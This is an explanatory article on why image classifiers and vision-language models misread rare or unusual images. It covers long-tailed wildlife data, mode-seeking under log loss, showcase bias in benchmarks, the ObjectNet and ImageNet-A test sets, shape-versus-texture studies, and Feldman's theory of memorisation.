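# Why image recognition models fail on rare and unusual instances

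## What counts as an unusual image, and three explanations of why models misread it

Image recognition programs use artificial intelligence to name or describe what a picture shows, or to answer a question about it. Ecologists use them to sort wildlife photographs, radiologists to go through scans, and security firms to watch camera feeds. Training adjusts millions of numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels people have attached to a large set of pictures, so nobody writes rules for what a horse looks like.

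Image recognition models now do very well on typical pictures but much worse on some pictures that people read at a glance, such as a chair lying on its side or a dog with a fifth leg. An unusual instance is an image that people read correctly but whose content, form or viewpoint is rare in the model's training data. One explanation of the failures is that models depend on examples seen in training. Another is that they pick whichever answer is usually right. The third concerns the people judging the models, since demonstrations and tests consist mostly of pictures on which neither weakness shows.

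### From pixels to an answer

A classifier is a model with a fixed list of possible labels. It receives an image as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Successive layers of arithmetic turn that grid into increasingly abstract features, from edges and textures to parts of objects. The last layer produces one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the labels are dog, wolf and horse and the scores are 5, 3 and 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by the total, which gives about 88% for dog, 12% for wolf and under 1% for horse. The model outputs all three probabilities, and the program then reports only the most probable label, dog.

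Models are trained on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The textbook chapter *7.2 Supervised Learning Foundations* describes the aim as predicting the output for examples that were not in the training data. The loss is a formula that measures how far each prediction is from the correct output. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. This is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure changes the model's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the loss.

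A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so it has no fixed list of labels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual parts of a VLM. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting mechanism makes those numbers available to a language model, which writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

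VLMs also learn from examples. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), each example consists of an image, a question and an answer, and the log loss applies to the tokens of the answer. Training changes only the small module that connects the visual encoder to the language model, so the language model keeps everything it learned from text, including how many legs a dog has. This knowledge can be enough to answer quite a few questions about dogs correctly without an image, so the experiments pair each test with a "blind" control that uses the same model and prompt but no image.

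### Three ways for a picture to be unusual

The simplest case is a rare class, a kind of thing that seldom appears in the training data. Collections of real photographs tend to contain a few very common classes and many rare ones, which researchers call the long tail. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) stresses that these rare classes have a large influence together, even though each one is small. For example, *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) uses 3.7 million photographs from automatic cameras in North America, covering 48 classes of animal. Over half of the photographs show domestic cows, and six classes have fewer than 20 pictures each.

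A common class can also appear in a rare form or from a rare viewpoint. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* (2019) notes that standard tests generally show objects in their ordinary places, like a kettle on a stove. A slightly odd scene can be enough to make a model fail. Having many training pictures of an animal also evidently does not guarantee that a model will recognise it somewhere else. Wild boar is among the most common classes in Liu and Burghardt's training data, yet their best model recognised 0.05% of the wild boar in photographs from a separate collection, Missouri Camera Traps, and mostly labelled them red deer.

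In the remaining case, the object is familiar but one detail is wrong. Such a picture is a counterfactual image, one altered so that the canonical answer is false. The canonical answer is the one true of a typical member of the kind, such as red for a strawberry or four legs for a dog. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced a dataset of these images, made by taking objects with a widely known colour or size and changing it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured images from that dataset, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. Models do especially badly on leg counts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five VLMs averaged 2.12% accuracy on birds and mammals with an added leg.

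Real pictures often mix these kinds of rarity. A horse photographed at night with only its hindquarters in the frame is both a rare class and a rare view, which makes it hard to tell why a model misread it.

### Dependence on seen examples

On this explanation, a model recognises little beyond what resembles its training examples. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out that common classes supply more images, so they appear in more training batches and account for more of the adjustments to the model. As a result, the model learns features that are good at telling common things apart. Label memorisation is the extreme case, where a model gets a training example right only because that example was in its training set.

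If this is correct, accuracy on a kind of picture should rise with the number of similar pictures in training. More tellingly, changing how much each training mistake counts should not help much, because giving more weight to mistakes on a rare animal does not show the model views of the animal that are missing from the training pictures.

The wildlife study comes close to testing this. Liu and Burghardt first capped every class at 100,000 pictures, which left 816,495 in total and reduced cows from over half of the data to at most about 12%. They then compared ordinary log loss with three losses designed for long-tailed data. One, weighted cross-entropy, counts errors on rare classes more heavily. Another, LDAM, requires the model to separate rare classes from the others by a wider margin. The best combination scored 99.40% on held-out photographs from the same collection, but 52.55% on nine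 of the same species, all from the long tail, in an independent collection called ENA. It misidentified all 63 horses and all 427 wild turkeys in ENA.

Most of the remedy's gain came, unexpectedly, from a schedule that shrinks the training steps when progress stalls. Adding it to ordinary log loss raised the score on the ENA photographs from 38.27% to 48.27%, about 10 of the 14 points gained. The special loss added the rest. No configuration solved the problem for the worst species. Liu and Burghardt conclude that the trouble lies in what the model learned to represent, and their pictures make this plausible. The horses in the training images were often blurred or half hidden, while the test images added night scenes, odd poses and partial views.

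However, some evidence suggests that models can recognize certain rare classes well. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) examines CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 object classes, and the captions in one training set mentioned 29 of them fewer than ten times each. CLIP still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of the 29, including 100% on a class mentioned three times, though it scored 0% on a class mentioned once. The counts come from matching class names to captions and may miss some pictures, but the undercount would have to be large to eliminate the pattern. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) also cites earlier work in which accuracy was higher on some rare classes than on common ones.

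So the number of pictures with a given label is by itself a poor guide to how well a model will recognize new ones. A model learning to recognize a rare breed of dog can presumably use what it learned from thousands of pictures of other dogs. The explanation still holds if "similar examples" includes these pictures, but then we need an independent measure of similarity, or the explanation will fit any result.

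### Choice of the likely answer

People sometimes attribute these failures to "averaging", meaning that the model has blended its training data and lost the rare case. Whether that is true depends on the loss. In a small example from the textbook chapter, five people take holidays of 1, 6, 6, 2 and 1 days, and a program must make one prediction for all of them. Under squared error, the loss is the sum of (Y − p)², where Y is each true value and p is the prediction. Its slope with respect to p is −2 times the sum of (Y − p), which is zero exactly when p is the mean. The best prediction is therefore 3.2 days, which matches none of the five holidays. *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) describes the general form of this failure, in which one input has several valid outputs and their mean is normally some distance from all of them.

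Under log loss, the best prediction is a distribution that matches the observed frequencies, with 40% for one day, 20% for two and 40% for six, so the values stay separate instead of being blended. If the program must then give one answer and is scored only on whether it is right, it should give the mode, the most frequent value (here a tie between one and six).

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to add colour to grey photographs. This task has many right answers, since an apple may be red, green or yellow, and networks trained on squared error produced greyish, washed-out pictures. Their network estimated probabilities over 313 colours for each point, and they gave extra weight to rare colours in training. Taking the mode of these probabilities produced vivid but patchy results, including red splotches on a bus, while taking the mean brought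 back a sepia tint, so they used a compromise between the two. Viewers who had to pick the fake from a pair chose the real photograph in 32% of trials, against 21% for the squared-error version. Perfect colours would score 50%. Without the extra weight on rare colours the figure was 25%, so replacing squared error accounted for only part of the gain.

If 1 in 10,000 pictured dogs had five legs and the rest had four, a model trained on squared error, with no other information, would output 4.0001 legs. A classifier would assign 99.99% probability to four legs and 0.01% to five. The five-leg answer is lost only when the program reports just the most probable label. This is called mode-seeking, and it means that less probable true answers never appear.

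Those starting percentages are the model's prior, what it expects before it weighs the details of the image. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine a prior with evidence, by multiplying the odds. Say the details of one picture favour five legs by 200 to 1, meaning that they are 200 times as likely to occur with a five-legged dog as with a four-legged one. The odds of five against four go from 1 : 9,999 to 200 : 9,999, and the probability of five is

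200 / (200 + 9,999) ≈ 2%.

The model outputs "four" even when the evidence for five is fairly strong. It switches to "five" only when the details favour five by more than 9,999 to 1. If they favour five by 100,000 to 1, for example, the probability of five is 100,000 / 109,999, or about 91%.

The 2% answer is reasonable for ordinary photographs. Among those with that much evidence for a fifth leg, about 98 in 100 show a four-legged dog, perhaps with a second dog standing behind it. In a set where half the dogs have five legs, the same 200 to 1 evidence would justify 99.5% confidence in five, but a trained model still uses the prior it learned in training, so its answer is far too low.

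Drawing the answer at random from the model's distribution, instead of taking the top one, helps only a little. At 2%, "five" would come up about once in 50 tries. Many systems also sharpen the distribution before drawing from it by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of one half squares the odds, so "five" would come up about once in 2,500 tries.

No network literally carries out this sum, and nobody has measured the 200. What the sum does is show where two explanations part. If the ratio is low because the model never learned features that register a fifth leg, the fault is dependence on seen examples. If the ratio is high and "four" still wins, the fault lies with the prior and the habit of picking the top answer. There is also a limiting case in which they coincide: with no five-legged dog anywhere in training, log loss on the training data is lowest when "five" has a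 probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can multiply zero into something else. (Softmax gets close to zero without ever reaching it.)

If models misread unusual images because they choose the likely answer, most errors should fall on the canonical answer or a common class. Errors should also become less common when the evidence gets stronger or something weakens the prior. Liu and Burghardt's turkey results fit this in part. The model labelled 193 of the 427 turkeys as "unidentified bird", which gets the broad category right, but it labelled 113 as wild boar, which do not look much like turkeys. Of the 63 horses, it labelled 28 as cows and 19 as red deer. These errors are less informative because both animals are common in training and roughly horse-shaped.

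A cleaner way to separate the causes is to keep the features fixed and retrain only the last layer on a more even mix of classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline* takes this approach. Any accuracy on rare classes that retraining recovers must have been available from the existing features but suppressed by the original last layer. Closing the remaining gap probably requires better images.

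### Showcase bias

Suppose a program ignores its input and answers "four" whenever it is asked how many legs a dog has. On ordinary photographs, where 1 dog in 10,000 has five legs, it scores 99.99%. The same program scores 50% on a test where half the dogs have an extra leg.

Showcase bias means overestimating a system's ability because it was judged on demonstrations or test images more typical than those it will handle in use. The term is only a descriptive label with no established definition in the field, but the idea is familiar. Burnell et al. (2023) point out that an aggregate score depends on the instances in the test as well as on the system. For example, a gender classifier that does worse on darker faces will score much higher if it is tested only on light-skinned faces. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, compares such systems to pupils who prepare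 for an exam on thousands of old papers. The point matters more with counterfactual images, because a correct answer on the normal version doesn't show that a model used the picture, as *CounterCount* (2026) notes of counting.

Showcase bias explains why the errors are surprising, but does not cause them. It predicts that the same model will score lower on less typical test pictures, and that breaking down its original average score would already have revealed the failures.

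The wildlife results show both. Automatic cameras shoot in bursts, so a random split puts nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. Liu and Burghardt regard their 99.40% as saturated for this reason. In the harder test, the average also hides failures on individual species. Horses make up 63 of the 3,389 ENA photographs. Getting all of them wrong lowers the overall score by less than two percentage points, so a reader who saw only the 52.55% would not know that the model could not recognise a horse. Researchers who work on long-tailed data often report accuracy separately for classes with many, a medium number of, and few training pictures. This would expose such a failure if it affected a whole group, but the group's average can still hide a failure on a single species.

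Average accuracy is still a valid measure. For someone who will only count legs on ordinary dogs, 99.99% is the right figure and the program works well. The average is misleading when the pictures in use differ from those in the test, or when a rare error does more harm than a common one. A missed disease is worse than a needless second scan, and conservationists often set up cameras to find rare animals.

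## Household objects photographed from odd angles: the ObjectNet test

ImageNet's photographs, like those in most other large collections, came from the web. People post pictures they think are worth sharing, so a chair usually appears upright, in decent light and with little in front of it. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit keeps many backgrounds, angles and odd-looking objects out of the data. A classifier can also identify a kettle partly by recognising the stove it usually stands on.

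An ordinary test does not expose this shortcut, because its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Barbu and colleagues therefore built a test set of new photographs in which the room, the camera angle and the object's pose were as unrelated as possible to what the object was.

### How workers took the photographs

The team started with 420 common household objects and dropped 107, leaving 313 classes. Beds, for example, were too hard to move, and too few homes had golf clubs. The team then hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph the remaining objects at home.

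A phone app offered each worker ten object names, and the worker picked one that was in the house. The app then showed a rectangular box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, rotating from the object's usual pose to the requested one. The worker carried the object to a given room, matched its pose to the box on the camera screen and took the picture. Workers never saw an example photograph, because it might have led them to choose a similar-looking object.

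For each photograph, the app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 object rotations, giving 600 possible combinations. The average class has about 160 photographs, which cover at most about a quarter of these combinations.

The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000, the same number as in ImageNet's test set. In 23% of cases the worker had photographed a screen showing the object instead of the object itself. Checkers had instructions to be permissive, so that they would not reject a photograph merely because the object was hard to recognise.

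ObjectNet is limited to movable indoor objects, and workers matched the requested pose only to within about 20 degrees. Some objects are also more likely than others to appear in someone's hand. Even with these limits, the room in a photo now gives very little information about which object is shown.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its pictures to adjust a model. Each photograph also has a one-pixel red border, which makes it easier to detect copies in training data.

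### The fall in accuracy

ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. Barbu and colleagues tested only on these, so unfamiliar labels could not explain a network's errors. They ran six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own pictures of the same classes.

Accuracy fell by about the same amount under both of the usual scoring methods. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most probable label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five most probable. ResNet-152, a widely used network from 2016, had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. It recognised 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of plates, pitchers and French presses.

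People did far better. In a pilot study, seven annotators were right about 95% of the time when asked which objects were in a scene. Seven is a small sample, but the gap between 95% and 29% is so large that a bigger study would probably not change that conclusion.

Networks that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet, and the gap between the two scores stayed roughly constant from 2012 to 2018. The ImageNet ranking was therefore a reliable way to choose among the six networks, but ImageNet scores greatly overstated how often a network would recognise a plate at home, as showcase bias predicts.

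It is harder to say how much each change contributed. For every class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, angles and rotations from best to worst, and they averaged the rankings over all classes. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between the best and worst camera angles, and 20 between the best and worst rotations. They take this as evidence that all three matter, and add that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels on photos taken under the better conditions.

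This analysis probably overstates the effects, because ranking rooms or camera angles by accuracy produces a gap even when they make no difference. If a network recognised an object 29% of the time in every room, with about 41 photographs per room, chance alone would put roughly 15 percentage points between its best and worst rooms. For the three camera angles, the gap would be about 10 points. Chance produces smaller gaps for classes that the network nearly always gets wrong, so it may not explain the whole result. But selecting the better conditions after seeing the scores has the same problem, and neither calculation shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from pose.

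In a second, more informative experiment, the team made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures, leaving the model's features unchanged. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%. Sixteen raised it to 45%, and 64 to only 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on average.

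With its features fixed, ResNet-152 recovered only about half of the accuracy it had lost, and some of that recovery may have come from having fewer labels to choose from. This suggests that the network had never learned features that work for a plate seen edge-on, which fits the explanation that models depend on the examples they were trained on.

### Borji's objection

The computer vision researcher Ali Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that ObjectNet had set the networks the wrong task. The networks were classifiers trained mostly on pictures of single objects, but ObjectNet gave them photographs of whole rooms. In Borji's view, this tested object detection, which requires finding an object among other things, as well as object recognition, which only requires naming it. If a photograph labelled "desk lamp" also shows a printer, a network that answers "printer" gets no credit.

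He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes. He then ran six networks on the boxes and on the full photographs, and they scored 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. In one case, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

That comparison makes the recovery look larger than it was. Borji's scores on the full photographs were lower than the published ones, and the ObjectNet code was not available to help him find out why. Compared with the published scores, using the boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points. Even with a generous 30 points added to the published results, he estimates that a gap of at least 15 points remains. He concludes, like the ObjectNet team, that the networks do very badly on these pictures.

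A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), makes the objection more strongly and suggests that the fall in accuracy could be "merely" a result of training on individual objects. The earlier numbers do not support this, since a substantial gap remained after cropping.

The ObjectNet paper gives some evidence against clutter as the cause of the drop in accuracy. It describes the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, and says many of the backgrounds are not especially cluttered. Borji thought the scenes looked busier than ImageNet's, but he did not count the objects in them. If a network had named another object in the photo first, such as a printer, and the labelled lamp second, top-5 scoring would have counted the answer as correct. That should have made the drop smaller, but it was just as large.

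Besides removing a distracting printer, cropping makes the object larger in the frame and means that a person has already found it. Whether this help is fair depends on the use. An app that asks people to tap the thing they want identified gets something close to Borji's boxes. A household robot has to find the object itself, so its designers should care more about the score on the full photograph.

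Some of the remaining errors come from problems in the dataset. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, a pet food container that could be identified only by reading the text on it, and a tennis racket that people could hardly recognise. Such pictures do not count as unusual instances here, because people also get them wrong. If the pilot figure of 95% is about right, they account for perhaps five points of the drop in accuracy.

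The newest network in the original test dates from 2018, so the gap of 40 to 45 points can't be assumed to hold for today's models. Recognition has improved since then. In an experiment with different pictures, *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that recent models matched or exceeded human accuracy overall. The best included vision transformers, which compare patches from all over an image, and CoCa, which was trained on images with text. Newer models have therefore probably closed some of the ObjectNet gap, but results on different pictures can't show how much.

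### Rare cases and collected failures

The ObjectNet team chose the rooms and angles before any network had processed a photograph. ImageNet-A's builders, working the same year, used a network to select their test photographs. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they gathered photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, ran a ResNet-50 network on them, and deleted every picture that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. They also removed pictures of several objects by hand, which left 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes.

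The ResNet-50 used for filtering would score zero on these photographs, however good it was. Other networks also look worse than they are. Suppose two networks, A and B, are each 90% accurate on 10,000 photographs, and half of A's 1,000 errors are also errors for B. On a test made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the builders had filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed.

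*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, calls its selection method adversarial filtration. The method removes easy pictures, including those that a network can get right from an irrelevant clue such as the background. Networks with quite different designs also do badly on the remaining photographs, so the difficulty isn't specific to one ResNet-50. This makes the set useful for finding weaknesses that networks share and for checking whether a new model has overcome them. But because the easy pictures were removed, a score of 10% on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a model misreads 90% of unusual pictures, let alone 90% of all pictures.

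Whether a dataset is a test of rare cases or a collection of failures depends on how its pictures were chosen. Anyone can apply a rule like "a chair lying on its side" without running a model, and a model might do well on such chairs. Choosing only chairs that ResNet-50 misclassified guarantees a bad score for at least that model. It also helps if the builders say how many pictures they looked at and discarded, since 7,500 errors would be alarming from 10,000 photographs but not from ten million.

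By this standard, ObjectNet is mostly a test of rare cases. The one small exception is that the team removed photographs of screens based on model performance, because they were very easy for models. A better reason to remove them was that they did not follow the instructions.

A fair test of rare cases still does not give the error rate in ordinary use, because it includes far more of them than anyone would meet. Say a network recognises 75% of upright chairs and 30% of chairs on their sides. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 52.5%. In a home where 2% of chairs are on their sides, it would score

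0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 30% = 74.1%.

ObjectNet records the requested room, angle and rotation for every photograph, so a user can make roughly this calculation for a particular setting. A user can't do this with ImageNet-A, because its photographs were selected for a network's failure on them, and nobody knows how often such pictures turn up in a given home.

### Outline and texture

Turning a chair on its side changes its outline in the picture but not its wood or fabric. This should have little effect on accuracy if networks rely on texture alone, whereas networks that rely on the outline would have to learn how it changes with the angle, as people evidently do.

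In a study in the journal *iScience*, reported in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He of New York University and their colleagues compared people with more than 200 neural networks. To separate outline from texture, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some images became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed the overall shape.

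No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and errors across all conditions. Whenever the outline was the only clue, the networks did worse than people. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the cat or the butterfly, while most of the networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "nematode".

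Those answers are more reasonable than they sound, because a cat made of crosses contains both a cat shape and a grid, and "chain mail" is a fair description of the grid. A network that can report only one label might have ranked "cat" second, in which case the failure would partly be mode-seeking. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a problem with shape, since they contain no texture to compete with the outline. But solid black shapes may be rare in training data, so the result does not prove that networks cannot learn outlines.

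EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* quotes He as saying that current vision models do not fully resemble people, despite training on huge numbers of photographs that people took. Neither news report gives accuracy figures for the separate conditions, so the size of the gap is unclear. dpa-AFX says that networks trained on both images and text came closer to human results overall, but lost that advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only clue. So a model can improve a great deal on ordinary photographs and still have this weakness.

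Researchers disagree about the remedy. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the design of convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbouring regions of an image. He argues that more data will not remove their bias towards texture and that they need new ways to relate distant parts of an image. His claim covers only purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes through the layers once and in one direction. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) finds that vision models differ in how they process whole shapes, and recommends designs and training methods that combine texture with overall arrangement. These differences are a reason to doubt that all networks share one fixed limit, though Kayyam does not claim that they do.

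Recognizing objects from unusual viewpoints may also require some understanding of their three-dimensional form. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compared people with three networks, including ResNet-50, on objects seen from typical and untypical angles. Shading and inner contours help people by different amounts at the two kinds of angle, which suggests that people form a sense of the object's volume. A network that gained equally from these cues at both would probably be matching flat images instead.

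Computer-rendered images allow tighter control of the viewing angle than workers' photographs. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) uses 68,200 grey images of 200 three-dimensional objects, with 341 images of each object from different viewpoints. It measures shape recognition by checking which images a network places closest together. The test can vary the viewpoint in small steps while keeping the object the same, which is impossible when every worker photographs a different teapot. However, the grey renderings look less like real objects in a kitchen than photographs do.

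### From test pictures to the field

ObjectNet changed the pictures on purpose, but pictures also change when people use a model somewhere new. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that biologists too often treat a good benchmark score as evidence that a model will work elsewhere. Their *PLOS Biology* article is a Perspective, an argued opinion based on other people's experiments.

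The main argument is that an error rate measured on test pictures applies to the pictures in use only if both sets vary in the same ways. A camera in a forest may record an animal at any distance or angle, against any background and next to any other species. The number of combinations grows so fast that no finite test set can cover them. ObjectNet has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its roughly 160 photographs per class can't cover all 600 combinations.

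The article's most striking example is a 2020 study of a network trained on over three million camera-trap photographs from 18 projects across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate on pictures like its training data, but its accuracy fell to 36% in the worst case on other collections from the same region. Liu and Burghardt's wildlife model also lost nearly half its accuracy on a new collection. *From pixels to conservation* reports a smaller drop in Africa, where one model reached 96.6% accuracy across 48 species in the Serengeti, but models trained there scored 60 to 70% in other African ecosystems.

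Some studies find a smaller loss. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of AI for camera traps, treats the question as unsettled because some classifiers trained on broad data from many sites have worked acceptably in new places. Variety in the training data may matter more than quantity, but the network trained on 18 projects shows that variety doesn't guarantee good performance either.

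Networks generalise to new poses and rooms, but much less well than their ImageNet scores suggest. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right, far more than it would have by guessing among 113 classes, and the networks did better still on Borji's boxes. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray therefore go too far when they write that a model trained on categories such as "bottle" or "phone" will have "no ability" to identify cases outside the visual range of its training.

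They sensibly recommend that researchers publish the test images behind an accuracy figure and state the conditions in which they expect the figure to hold. They also recommend linking to a preview tool, a web page where users can run the model on their own pictures before adopting it. Users who have labelled some of those pictures can then measure the model's accuracy on their own task.

For rare cases, though, a random sample of your own pictures may not be enough. If a species appears in one photograph in 1,000, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none (0.999 to the power of 500). A model that misreads every picture of the species could then still get a perfect score. A conservation group would do better to seek out pictures of the rare species, including some taken in daylight, at night and from behind.

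## Rare training photographs that models learn by heart

By the end of training, an image classifier's answers typically match the labels on 95 to 100% of its training pictures, even if its accuracy on new pictures is only 50 to 80%. Some of those training labels are wrong, and the model could not have worked them out from the other pictures. Networks can also reach over 90% training accuracy on a version of ImageNet with random labels. Nothing connects those pictures to their labels, so the networks must have memorized most of them individually.

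Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorizing rare training pictures is often necessary. If the data have a long tail, a model that does not learn its odd training pictures individually will do worse on new pictures too. The traditional view is that such memorization is overfitting, a fault that good training should prevent.

### A score for memorisation

Feldman's definition of label memorisation compares models trained with and without a particular picture:

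memorisation = chance of the correct label with the picture in training − chance of the correct label without it

These are chances because each training run starts from different random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Suppose 100 models train on a dataset that includes a photograph of a hairless cat, and 95 of them label it "cat". Another 100 train on the same dataset without that photograph, and 15 label it "cat". The memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An ordinary tabby might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because models can learn to recognise it from the other cat photographs. A cat mislabelled "toaster" might score 0.90 − 0.00 = 0.90, because an answer counts as correct if it matches the label in the dataset, even when that label is wrong.

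A high score does not mean that the model has stored the photograph or could reproduce it. The definition covers only the label.

### Why a one-off picture is worth learning

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many small groups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these groups are common and many are rare. He assumes that a model may not do well on a group until it has trained on at least one example from it, and that one example probably helps with the rest of the group.

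Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs. The world contains 100 uncommon groups, each making up 1 in 1,000 pictures, and 100,000 extremely rare groups, each making up 1 in a million. Common groups make up the rest. On average, about 37 of the uncommon groups and 100 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set. If the model would otherwise get these groups wrong, learning the 37 uncommon labels lets it classify another 3.7% of future pictures correctly, while learning the 100 extremely rare ones adds only 0.01%.

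The training procedure cannot separate the 37 useful pictures from the 100 useless ones, because each of the 137 is a single picture unlike the others. Skipping them all would lose the 3.7%, so the best policy is to learn all 137.

Wrong labels cause the same difficulty. If an ordinary tabby is labelled "toaster", thousands of other tabbies contradict the label, and learning it can only do harm. A one-off picture has no similar pictures to check its label against, but that label is still the best available guess as long as most labels in the dataset are right. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled pictures and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. A person could often tell them apart at a glance, having seen far more than the training set contains.

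Feldman proved a lower bound on what a model loses by not learning these pictures:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × number of one-off training pictures the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average share of future pictures that belong to the same group as a one-off training picture. In the example above it is 3.7% divided by 137, or about 0.027%.

For a more realistic case, Feldman used a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training pictures, about 17% of the training pictures are one-offs. If there are ten equally common classes, even the best possible algorithm gets about 15% of new pictures wrong, and one that fails to learn the one-offs gets about 7% more wrong.

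The unavoidable 15% comes from groups with no training example. For those groups, the best any algorithm can do in Feldman's model is give the most likely label.

The theory makes strong assumptions, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far they apply to more typical datasets. In its simplest version, the theory assumes that what a model learns about one group doesn't help it with another. Real networks share features between groups, which is presumably how CLIP recognised some classes that its training captions rarely mentioned.

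### Thousands of networks, each missing some pictures

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real photographs. They trained each network on a different random 70% of the training set. With 2,000 runs on ImageNet, each picture was present in about 1,400 and absent from about 600, so the same runs produced a score for every picture. Applying the definition directly would require retraining repeatedly without each picture in turn, which takes millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 pictures.

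They did 4,000 runs each on two smaller datasets. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 tiny training pictures in 100 classes, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

The same runs also gave the influence of each training picture on each test picture. Influence is the chance that a model labels the test picture correctly if its training set included the training picture, minus the chance if it didn't. If 80% of networks recognise an odd-looking bobsled after training on a picture of a similar one, and 55% do without it, the influence is 0.25.

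About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but if memorised pictures were mostly useless, we would expect removing them to do less harm than removing random ones. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most random pictures are easy, so the model would get them right even without training on them.

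Individual pairs of pictures provide better evidence. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

| Dataset | Strong pairs | Test pictures in them | Share of test set | Test pictures with only one strong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
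| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the pairs looked alike to a person. MNIST has few of these pairs, which fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

To test whether the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs mattered, Feldman and Zhang trained models 100 times with them and 100 times without. Removing them cut accuracy on the 888 dependent test pictures from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and those 888 pictures accounted for 2.38 points of that drop. The removed pictures were therefore almost no use except for recognising their look-alikes.

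On ImageNet the strong pairs involve under 3% of the test set, but the method misses many cases of dependence. If the training set has two similar photographs of an overturned chair, removing one does little because the other remains, so neither gets a high influence score. The method can also overstate dependence. Training on 70% of the data leaves some pictures without similar ones, so they seem more dependent on memorisation than they would be in full training. Chance is a smaller worry, since two separate sets of runs on CIFAR-100 selected pairs with an overlap of about 82%.

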